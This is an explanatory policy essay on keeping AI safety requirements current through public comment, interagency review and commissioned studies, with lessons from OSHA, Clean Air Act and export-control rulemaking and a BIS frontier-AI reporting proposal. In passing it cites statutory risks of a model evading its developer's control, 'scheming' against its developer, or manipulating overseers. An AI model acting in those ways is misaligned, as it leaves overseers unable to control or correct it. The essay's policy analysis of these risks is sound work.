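# Public comment, interagency review and commissioned studies as ways to keep AI safety requirements current

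## How safety requirements go out of date, and three ways to update them

AI safety requirements are legal duties on companies that develop artificial intelligence, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities or reporting a serious accident. Many of them rely on a fixed requirement list, meaning risks, thresholds or safeguards that a legislature or an agency has written into a law or rule. The list stays the same until someone formally changes it, even as the technology changes. Governments find out what such a list leaves out mainly by inviting public comments, asking other agencies to examine a draft or a risk, and commissioning research. Most of what they learn has no legal force until a legislature, or an agency with the right powers, acts on it.

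American laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are an example of a fixed list. The State of California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning as well as the original run. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the number and the way of counting. So does the Illinois act that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that reached Congress later that month, uses the same threshold.

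The four texts also agree, nearly word for word, on what counts as a catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
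- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

(The federal bill adds cyber weapons to the first item, and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available.)

The main duties follow from these definitions. A large developer, defined in the state laws as one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework need not cover dangers outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

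### How a list fails

Requirements fail most obviously when they don't cover a kind of harm because nobody thought to list it. The words "single incident", for example, exclude a chatbot that damages thousands of users' mental health one user at a time, however large the total harm. Legislators leave some risks out deliberately, but they can only leave a risk to another bill if they have thought of it. The law firm Goodwin notes that SB 53 does not focus on bias, misinformation or privacy, and ZwillGen (2025), another firm, describes separate state bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment.

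The risks a bill lists depend a lot on who drafts it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a different federal bill that uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but has a different list. It would have the Department of Energy run tests for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, but also "scheming behavior" (roughly, a model covertly working against its developer's intentions), threats to critical infrastructure, and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition.

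A threshold can also go out of date while the list of harms remains sound. The operation count is a proxy for ability that a developer can estimate before training starts, but better algorithms weaken the link between operations and ability. Suppose a new training method cuts the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of ten. A model that used to take 3 × 10^26 operations would then take 3 × 10^25, and the law would no longer cover it, though its abilities would be unchanged. California's legislators anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

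Cheaper hardware creates the opposite problem. As the price of 10^26 operations falls, the threshold starts to cover smaller developers whose models may be far from the frontier. The FRONTIER Act would require the official in charge to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting the threshold, but would allow the official only to raise it. Raising the threshold helps with cheaper hardware but doesn't address a dangerous model that needs less computing than before.

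A requirement can also go out of date because the safeguard it names stops working or a better one appears. For example, a rule might require developers to fine-tune every model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers would have to keep doing this even if researchers found that it no longer made models safer. The state laws mostly avoid this problem by naming no technical method. They leave the choice to the developer, who must review its framework at least once a year. The methods used to check the developer's work can still go out of date, and the FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke the license of an outside verifier whose methods new technology had made obsolete.

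### Notice and comment

Rulemaking is the process by which an agency makes binding rules under power that a legislature has given it. The usual federal form, notice-and-comment, comes from section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the United States Code. It runs like this:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It must cite its legal authority and give either the terms of the rule or a description of the issues.
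2. Anyone interested may send in "written data, views, or arguments".
3. The agency considers what it has received and answers the significant comments.
4. It publishes the final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.
5. People who object can ask a court to review the rule.

The agency must follow the same steps to amend or repeal the rule later. Section 553 also gives any interested person the right to petition for a new rule or a change to an old one, so an outsider who spots a gap before the agency does can ask for a fix.

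Unlike an ordinary consultation, notice and comment requires the agency to answer the comments it receives. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, trace that duty to the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. An agency can ask for views through a request for information without proposing a rule, but it is then not required to reply. It can also skip notice and comment by issuing guidance, such as interpretations and policy statements, but these do not bind the public as law, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains.

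Comments can reveal a risk that the agency missed, but the final rule must still be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. This means that interested people should have anticipated the change and so had a fair chance to comment on it. Courts developed the test from 1974 onward (the phrase is not in Section 553), and the Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum* (2024) collects the cases. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a drone user objected that the Federal Aviation Administration had proposed to measure a control station's altitude by air pressure and then settled on GPS. He lost because the agency had asked for comments on both methods.

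If an agency proposes a rule on testing AI models for help with biological weapons, and a commenter shows that models are dangerous in an unrelated way, the agency would probably have to publish a supplemental notice and take comments again before it could add the new risk. Asking in the original notice what else it should regulate would not avoid this, because courts expect a notice to describe the alternatives "with reasonable specificity". Public comment therefore leads to a binding requirement most easily when the agency has already partly identified the risk.

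The statute has an exception that covers emergencies. An agency may skip notice and comment when it finds, for "good cause", that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". A 1947 government manual, which Hart-Curran and Kranz quote, gives the example of an accident investigation showing that an air-safety rule has to change at once. Judges read the exception narrowly. According to the Congressional Research Service, they accept a threat to public safety as good cause only if the agency has documented it in its record. An AI regulator with an incident report would have a decent case, but it would have a harder time justifying skipping notice and comment based on a forecast of what next year's models might do.

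Despite the strictness, agencies often use the exception. A government audit cited by the Congressional Research Service found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal, and that 77% of those relied on good cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that Hart-Curran and Kranz cite, found that agencies issued about 31% of final rules without notice and comment between January 20 and July 31, 2025.

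An agency that regards frontier AI as a national security matter might try to use another exception, the one for military and foreign affairs, but that would be risky. In 2026 a federal district court in Washington rejected the Justice Department's use of that exception for a rule on immigration appeals, because the department's theory would exempt essentially every immigration rule. The government has appealed.

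An agency in a hurry often issues an interim final rule, which is binding from the day it is published, and takes comments afterwards. The agency is then supposed to answer the comments and replace the rule with a final version, but often it never does. One analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found no replacement for 69% of interim rules under President Obama and 82% in the first Trump administration. The legal scholar Seidenfeld (2023) warns that even when the agency issues a replacement, it may be worse than the rule that ordinary notice would have produced. A plausible reason is that agencies find it hard to reconsider a rule they are already enforcing.

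### Review by other agencies

Other parts of the federal government also review draft rules. Executive Order 12866 requires an executive branch agency to send each significant draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, once before proposing the rule and again before making it final. The agency attaches an analysis of the rule's expected effects, and other departments can comment. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines an economically significant rule as one that would have an effect of $100 million or more a year or materially harm such things as competition, jobs, or public health or safety. A serious federal rule on frontier models would very likely qualify.

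Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose heads the president could not freely dismiss, were exempt from this system for more than 30 years, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *Executive Order Extends Unprecedented Supervision to Independent Agencies*. President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025), which requires all agencies, "including so-called independent agencies", to submit their significant rules, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In 2026, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* removed much of what had made those agencies independent by striking down the job protection of the Federal Trade Commission's members. Independent agencies may now have to justify new rules more rigorously, according to The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026).

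Interagency review can find risks that an agency has missed, because the people who understand pathogens, power grids or foreign intelligence work in different departments, and some of what they know could never go into a public comment. But the review begins only once an agency has a draft, so it cannot start an update that no agency has thought of. It is also a political check, since reviewers who can add a risk can also remove one or hold back the whole rule. The current administration strongly favors fewer rules. Executive Order 14192, described in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, told agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one. An agency that wanted to add an AI safeguard by rule would have to take that order into account too.

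Agencies can also consult each other informally, without a draft or an executive order, and the state laws allow this. New York's office may choose to share incident reports with other government bodies, and California's reviewers must consider input from "governmental entities". Neither state's law requires anyone to act on the input they receive.

### Commissioned studies

A commissioned study is research that a government orders from experts, an agency or an outside body to inform a decision. A governor can order one, as Gavin Newsom did in California after he vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024. A California State Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the resulting report. A legislature can also order studies in advance through a periodic review clause, a legal duty to re-examine a requirement at set intervals. All three state laws contain something similar.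 California's law calls for yearly recommendations from 2027 on its definitions of models and developers, but not on its definition of catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws call for a yearly report, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively, that includes any recommended updates to the law as a whole.

Unlike a comment period, a commissioned study is not limited to the subject of a proposal, so an expert group can raise a danger that no official has considered. But nobody has to act on its findings. Section 553 requires an agency to answer significant comments on its draft, whoever sent them, but does not require a legislature to respond to a report from its own experts. The review clauses in the three states require only a report. A study's findings also depend heavily on who chooses the authors and frames the question.

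When the body doing the review also makes the rules, it can act on what it finds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to re-examine the rules on frontier AI frameworks at least once a year and update them as the Under Secretary found "necessary or appropriate". Whether to update them would still be a matter of judgment, but the official who learned that a rule was inadequate would have the power to change it.

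### What an agency is allowed to change

Only up to a point, though. An agency has the powers that its statute gives it, and no amount of good evidence enlarges them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold and set minimum contents for frameworks. It would give no power to rewrite the definition of catastrophic risk. If every commenter, every department and a panel of experts all agreed that a fourth kind of harm belonged on the list, the Under Secretary could do no more than ask Congress to add it. A summary of the bill from Representative Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", and that seems fair. (The European Union has gone further with some of its lists, which the European Commission can amend by delegated act, without a new legislative procedure.)

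An agency might try to stretch a term already in the statute, for example by saying that a model evades "control" if it quietly manipulates the people who oversee it. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dates from a 1984 case, federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, but they do not have to defer to it.

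For AI rules this cuts in a particular way. An agency that updates its list by reinterpreting old words takes a bigger risk than it did before 2024. An agency with an express power to update is much safer, because *Loper Bright* left legislatures free to delegate discretion. When a statute tells an official to regulate as "appropriate", a court checks that the official stayed within the limits of the grant and reasoned properly, and it does not substitute its own policy. So the wording of the update clause matters more than it used to. (The ruling concerns federal agencies. State courts follow their own rules on how far to defer to state ones.)

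An agency also cannot easily find the power in an older, general law. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) studied the legal obstacles to requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model. They conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation, in part because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

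### Principles first, rules later

One way to keep safety requirements from going out of date is to make them less detailed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a duty to test models by a named protocol, with high-level principles, such as a duty to make systems "safe and secure". Rules make it clearer what companies must do and are cheaper to enforce, but principles adapt better to change and are less likely to encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers meet them, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and making the requirements more specific over time.

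They acknowledge that this rests on seven assumptions, and that relying more on rules might be better if the assumptions are wrong. They assume that risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that regulators can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty.

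The middle item on that list is the weak spot, because a regulator short of expertise and information has to decide whether a company with reasons to cut corners has met a vague standard. Schuett and colleagues recognize this, which is why two of their three recommendations concern oversight and capacity. Without a capable regulator, relying on principles would come close to letting companies regulate themselves.

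American frontier AI laws already combine principles with specific rules. The duty to publish a framework is closer to a principle, because the developer chooses which thresholds and safeguards to include. But the tests for whether that duty applies, 10^26 operations and a listed kind of harm, are specific rules. A flexible framework does not help with a model or harm that the tests exclude. And a federal regulator that wants to turn a principle into a specific binding rule still has to go through notice and comment.

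One objection is that the whole process is too slow. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure "may prove too burdensome for fast-paced AI regulation", and they consider the constraints on rulemaking the largest obstacle to their approval system. But that system would license whole models, which is a bigger task than changing a threshold or adding a test. The delays that section 553 itself imposes are also short. It requires 30 days before a rule takes effect and sets no minimum length for the comment period. Most of the time goes into assembling evidence that will survive in court, getting the draft through review and answering the comments. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for the entire process of making its first rules. Whether an agency can keep up that pace is easier to judge from fields outside AI, where regulators have been updating lists like these for decades.

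## The record outside AI: workplace chemicals, hacking tools and studies of delay

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, sets permissible exposure limits for several hundred chemicals. Each limit is the highest amount of a chemical that an employer may allow in workplace air. Most of the limits date from 1971. OSHA, unions and much of industry agree that many are too lax, but the agency has still not managed to update them.

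### A list from 1971

Congress wanted protections in place quickly when it passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, so for two years the law let OSHA adopt existing federal standards and industry consensus standards without public comment or a hearing. OSHA used this power in 1971 to adopt about 425 exposure limits, according to the appeals court ruling in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992). Most came from rules for government contractors, and those rules had copied a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) acknowledges that the limits mainly guard against immediate harm and don't reflect newer research on illness from long exposure at lower levels.

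Congress expected the list to change, and a Senate report called it "essential that such standards be constantly improved and replaced". But later changes had to go through a stricter procedure than ordinary notice and comment, with a public hearing if anyone asked for one and "substantial evidence" behind each decision. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court ruled that before tightening a limit, OSHA also had to show that workers faced a significant risk at the existing level.

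By 1988 OSHA had issued standards for only 24 individual substances. ACGIH, which could revise its list without anyone's approval, had kept updating it. The 1987 edition covered 168 substances that OSHA did not regulate and set stricter limits than OSHA's for 234 others.

### The attempt to update everything at once

OSHA concluded that regulating substances one at a time would take decades, and in June 1988 it proposed to cover more than 400 in a single rule. To save time, it considered only the substances for which ACGIH recommended a new or stricter limit. The public had 47 days to send initial comments. A 13-day hearing followed, and participants could send further evidence until October. The final rule, *Air Contaminants* (1989), came out in January, seven months after the proposal. It lowered 212 limits and set 164 new ones. OSHA had discussed over 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms.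 It estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, both sued. The industry groups complained that OSHA had lumped too many substances together and given them too little time to comment. The AFL-CIO argued that the limits were too weak and that OSHA had ignored every hazard for which ACGIH had no stricter limit. The argument about ignored hazards applies to any regulator that updates its list by copying another organization's.

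In July 1992 the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the whole rule. The judges accepted that OSHA could put many substances in one rule (they deferred to the agency on this under *Chevron*, so a court today would have to decide the point for itself). But they held that each limit had to "stand independently", with enough evidence to support it.

Many of the limits had too little evidence behind them. The one for bismuth telluride appeared to rest on a single study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. OSHA had cited no studies for its limit on aluminum welding fumes. Some limits were also too weak. OSHA estimated that its new limit for vinyl bromide, a carcinogen, would still leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over a working lifetime, and the only reason it gave for not setting a lower one was lack of time and resources.

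Those examples suggest that the court's objections had substance, but the result was perverse. The challengers had disputed only 23 of the 428 limits, yet the court threw out all 428. That restored the 1971 limits, which OSHA had adopted without having to prove anything about them. A demanding standard of proof for changes protects existing requirements, even when the case for them is weak.

### What happened to the limits afterwards

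OSHA tried again in 1995 with a much shorter list. Together with the federal research institute for workplace health, it picked 60 priority substances, then cut the list to 20. At a meeting in 1996, almost all the industry and union representatives agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's plan. The agency narrowed the list to seven, studied those for several years, and ended the project without proposing a rule. It dropped some substances because exposure had fallen since 1989 and companies had introduced controls on their own, and others because working out whether industry could comply would have taken too much staff time.

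In October 2014, OSHA (2014) reported that 95% of its exposure limits, which covered fewer than 500 chemicals, had not changed since 1971. David Michaels, who then ran the agency, said about 30 chemicals had received a new or updated limit since 1971, according to ISHN's *Michaels on PELs rule*, a trade press article. That month, OSHA issued a request for information that gave the public six months to submit ideas. It also said earlier suggestions had been "of limited value" because many of them took no account of what the agency had to prove in court.

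OSHA now tells employers on its website that many of its limits are "outdated and inadequate", and lists stricter limits from California, the federal research institute and ACGIH next to its own. It recommends that employers consider using the stricter limits, but this is guidance, so a company that meets only the 1971 limit does not break any exposure rule. The agency's recent chemical proposals have a different aim, and a hearing notice describes 16 proposed changes to respirator requirements for particular substances as part of a deregulatory program (OSHA, 2026).

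So OSHA knew about the gap in detail, had several better lists available, and had support for an update from groups as different as the American Public Health Association and the US Chamber of Commerce. More comments or another study would not have changed much. An AI agency that wanted to add twenty dangerous abilities to a list in one rule should expect to need separate evidence for each. Its rule would be easier to defend in court than OSHA's was if its statute kept the ordinary, more lenient standard of review.

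### Air quality: a review every five years

The Clean Air Act handles the same problem by requiring periodic reviews. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common air pollutants, and it must review each limit at least every five years and revise it where appropriate. The independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee examines the evidence and can recommend changes or new standards. The EPA must base the limits on public health and welfare and may not consider cost, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* explains. If the agency misses the deadline, citizens can ask a court to order the review.

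The EPA has missed the deadline from the beginning. Congress wanted the first round of reviews by the end of 1980, but the agency had finished only one of them by then, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors. It finished two others four years late. EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt (2018) wrote in a staff memo that the agency was "routinely taking twice that time". Walke (2025), in *Testimony of John D. Walke*, put the cycle at eight to ten years. Pruitt wanted lighter regulation and Walke is a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wants stricter limits, but they agree on this point.

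*NAAQS* (2026), an April account by the law firm Jenner & Block, found that reviews were overdue for five of the six pollutants. The table combines its findings with dates from the California Air Resources Board's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards*.

| Pollutant | Last review finished | Result | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate matter | 2024 | Stricter limit for fine particles | 2029 |
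| Ozone | 2020 | Kept the 2015 limit | 2025 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2019 | Kept the 2010 limit | 2024 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | Kept the 2010 limit | 2023 |
| Lead | 2016 | Kept the 2008 limit | 2021 |
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | Kept the 1971 limit | 2016 |

Pruitt tried to enforce the deadline by telling staff to finish the next ozone review by October 2020, and to save time by merging several scientific assessments and replacing the opening workshop with a request for information. His successor, Andrew Wheeler, also stopped using outside expert panels, saying this would keep reviews on time, according to Reilly (2020) in *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA*. The EPA finished in December, only about two months late, and left the limit at 70 parts per billion. In 2023 all but one of the advisory committee's members said that this limit did not protect health well enough,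 and recommended 55 to 60. This doesn't prove that rushing caused a bad decision, since the administration may have wanted to keep the limit anyway. But the committee had warned as early as 2006 that the EPA was always rushing to meet court deadlines, and the steps Pruitt and Wheeler cut had brought in outside expertise.

Environmental groups used to sue when a review ran late. Jenner & Block found no such suits pending over the five overdue reviews, because the groups expect to dislike what the current EPA would decide. The agency has also stopped defending its own 2024 limit for fine particles and has asked a court to cancel it, which would restore the 2012 limit. A duty to review requires the agency to make a decision, but whoever runs the agency at the time chooses the outcome. Congress may loosen the duty as well. Ripon Advance's *Carter’s CLEAR Act advances to full House for action*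 reports that a House committee voted 27 to 23 for the CLEAR Act in January 2026. Mondaq's *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments* says the committee's changes would lengthen the review cycle to ten years.

Even so, the air limits are far more current than the workplace ones. The EPA has tightened limits for lead, ozone and fine particles since 2008, while most of OSHA's limits have not changed since 1971. The review clause probably explains some of this difference, but the agencies' tasks also differ. The EPA sets these limits for only six pollutants and may ignore cost, whereas OSHA covers hundreds of chemicals and must show that each new limit is technically and economically feasible in the industries it affects.

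### Hacking tools: a definition that covered the defenders

Public comment achieved more in a dispute over export controls, where it stopped a badly drafted rule from taking effect. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their controls on sensitive exports, added tools for "intrusion software" to its list to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Wassenaar decisions take effect in a country only once it writes them into its own law, and the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to do this in May 2015. It allowed 60 days for comments, though it probably didn't have to take any, since export controls usually fall under the military and foreign affairs exception to the comment requirement.

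To count as intrusion software, software had to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path of execution so that it would run instructions from outside. The rule would have controlled the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada. The department planned a presumption of denial for products with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning attacks that use a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

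The department received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Security researchers pointed out that defenders do most of the things on the list. Someone who finds a flaw often writes a working attack to prove it is real, then sends the attack and an explanation to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under the proposal, that could count as exporting controlled technology. Discussing the attack with a foreign colleague in the same American office could count too, because US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. Bratus and colleagues had shown in 2014, before the proposal, that the definition also covered ordinary defensive techniques, some of which work by altering a program's path of execution.

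The drafters had some idea that this might be a problem. Their notice asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research on vulnerabilities, and the comments answered that question. But the department had not anticipated the scale of the harm.

Within days of the deadline, the department said it would write a new version. But the problem was in the international text, which the United States could not change alone, and American negotiators got only minor changes in 2016. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. They also narrowed the control on software. It still covered tools for creating or delivering intrusion software, but it no longer covered every tool for operating or communicating with such software, only those for its "command and control". The Commerce Department published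 an interim final rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. A new license exception in the rule lets companies send most of these products to most countries without applying for a license. It sets tighter conditions for some government customers and bars exports that the seller knows will be used to break into systems without permission.

The public found the mistake within two months, but the government took more than six years to put a better rule in place. Nearly four of those years came after the other countries had agreed to the fix. In the meantime, the United States had no rule aimed specifically at the spyware trade that had prompted the effort. Conditions also favored public comment in this case, because the people the rule would have hurt understood the technology, knew each other, and many worked for companies with lawyers. People harmed by a risk that a rule leaves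 out are seldom so well organized.

### Does procedure cause the delay?

Six years is long but not extraordinary. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office followed 16 rules at four agencies and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The office chose these rules as case studies, so the average may not hold for federal rules in general. Its later report, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), covered 58 significant OSHA standards from 1981 to 2010. Those took more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years.

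The best-known explanation is "ossification". In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that courts, the White House and Congress had each added demands until rulemaking became slow and rigid. Agencies that expect a lawsuit justify every decision at great length. They also issue guidance instead of rules, and they avoid revising old rules because that means going through the whole process again. This reluctance to revise matters most for a fixed list of requirements, and OSHA after 1992 fits the description well.

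Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the idea with data and found little support for it. Their *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used records of federal rulemakings from 1983 to 2006. It found that agencies issued many rules fairly quickly, and that procedural requirements seemed to speed rules up at first, though this effect weakened or reversed for long-pending proposals. A second study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), looked at Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and found only weak and mixed evidence of ossification. Richard Pierce objected the same year in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that most of the rules in such a sample are minor and uncontroversial, while McGarity's argument is about the important ones.

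Pierce's objection seems right here. A large dataset of mostly routine rules can show that the average rule moves quickly, but it is weak evidence about a rule that powerful companies will fight in court. More data of the same kind would not fix another problem, which is that an agency that expects to lose may never propose a rule. OSHA's seven substances never reached the proposal stage, so they would not appear in any measure of the time from proposal to final rule. The Yackees' work still shows that notice and comment is not slow in itself. A small change to an AI reporting form could go through in months, but a new limit on what frontier models may do would be much more like the OSHA cases.

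### Whose comments count

Businesses submit more comments than anyone else in many rulemakings, and there is decent evidence that their comments have more influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters asked for with how the final rule differed from the proposal. Agencies moved toward what businesses wanted, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Other groups had no comparable effect. The study's design cannot rule out that business comments were better, with more data that agencies could use. Even in that case, groups that can't afford lawyers and engineers would still be at a disadvantage.

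Much of the influence on a rule comes before there is a proposal to comment on. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. While drafting them, the EPA had an average of 84 recorded contacts per rule with industry and fewer than one with public interest groups. A final rule has to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so the people who help shape the draft also help decide what later commenters can change. The imbalance would probably be worse for frontier AI, where a few developers hold most of the evidence about their own models.

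### Fake comments and AI

The largest known abuse of a comment process was in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's office found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies, which wanted the repeal, produced about 8.5 million. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters by offering gift cards and prize draws, but most of them copied or invented names and consent instead. A 19-year-old college student who opposed the repeal submitted more than 7.7 million comments under made-up identities.

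The commission went ahead with the repeal, and there is little sign that the fake comments changed the result. Agencies have to answer significant points, not count comments as votes, and eight million copies of a form letter contain about as many significant points as one copy. Fake comments still make it harder for staff to find the useful ones, and they reduce public trust in the process.

AI removes the easiest way of spotting a fake, which is to look for repeated text. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho proposal about Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received. People whom he asked to tell them apart from human ones did no better than chance. (Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew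 them.)

In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected proposed rules to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that a consultant had organized the campaign with CiviClick, a platform that advertises its use of AI. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. Three denials are too few to establish how many of the emails were fake, or whether the board would have voted differently without them. But board members who answer to local politicians may well be swayed by the number of emails, whereas a court reviewing a federal rule would not be.

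For a technical rule, fabricated evidence is a bigger worry than comments filed under fake names. A model can write a thousand different comments, each with a plausible argument and citations that the agency has to check. If the agency ignores these comments, it risks missing a significant point and losing in court.

Agencies use their own software to handle comments. In 2021, a federal council of chief data officers tested a tool that groups similar comments so that staff can read one example from each group. This works well for form letters but is riskier for finding what a list has missed, because the most useful comment may resemble no other.

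*ProPublica* reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and hoped to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. That would speed up one stage of rulemaking. But OSHA's 1989 rule also reached the public quickly, and it failed in court because the agency could not explain why it had chosen each number.

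## Public comment on AI at the US Commerce Department

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that developers of the largest AI models report to it every quarter. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) pointed out that hardly anyone had noticed the proposal. Commenters found mistakes in the draft and suggested ways to catch dangers it would have missed. BIS appears never to have finished the rule.

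### Who would have reported, and what

President Biden had called for the reports in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act for legal authority. The act, a Korean War law, lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support the national defense. The government had mostly used this power for one-off studies of particular industries. BIS had done one on artificial intelligence in 1994, according to Bullock.

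The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tested its questions in a survey of AI companies before it proposed the rule. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) describes a speech in which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey. BIS sent it out on January 26, 2024, and required companies to answer. The BIS press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the survey a pilot.

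The proposed rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would have applied to any American person or company that did one of these things or planned to do so within six months:

- train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations;
- acquire or build a computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with links between machines faster than 300 gigabits a second.

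BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies were over these thresholds at the time. Each would have emailed BIS once a quarter to report its plans. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had 30 days to answer, and could have asked for clarifications within seven days. The questions had to cover:

- the company's training plans, and how it protected the training process;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected them;
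- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response;
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or risks to national security.

The topics "may not be limited to" these, according to the draft, so BIS could have asked about a danger that nobody had thought of in 2024 without amending the rule. Biden's order required the department to keep the thresholds up to date, but BIS had put them in the text of the rule, so each update would have needed a formal amendment.

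The proposed rule would have required companies to report what they were doing, but it would not have required safeguards or stopped any release. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposal but warned that reporting does not guarantee responsible behavior.

BIS took comments for 30 days, until October 11. The department had allowed twice as long for its intrusion software rule in 2015. BIS asked in particular how often companies should report, how to keep their information safe, and where to set the thresholds.

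### Mistakes that commenters caught

In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out a mistake in the draft. BIS had asked companies about "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests", but a model that performs better on a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon is more dangerous. BIS had taken the phrase from the executive order, so the mistake had gone uncorrected for almost a year. METR proposed asking about mitigations that improve safety instead.

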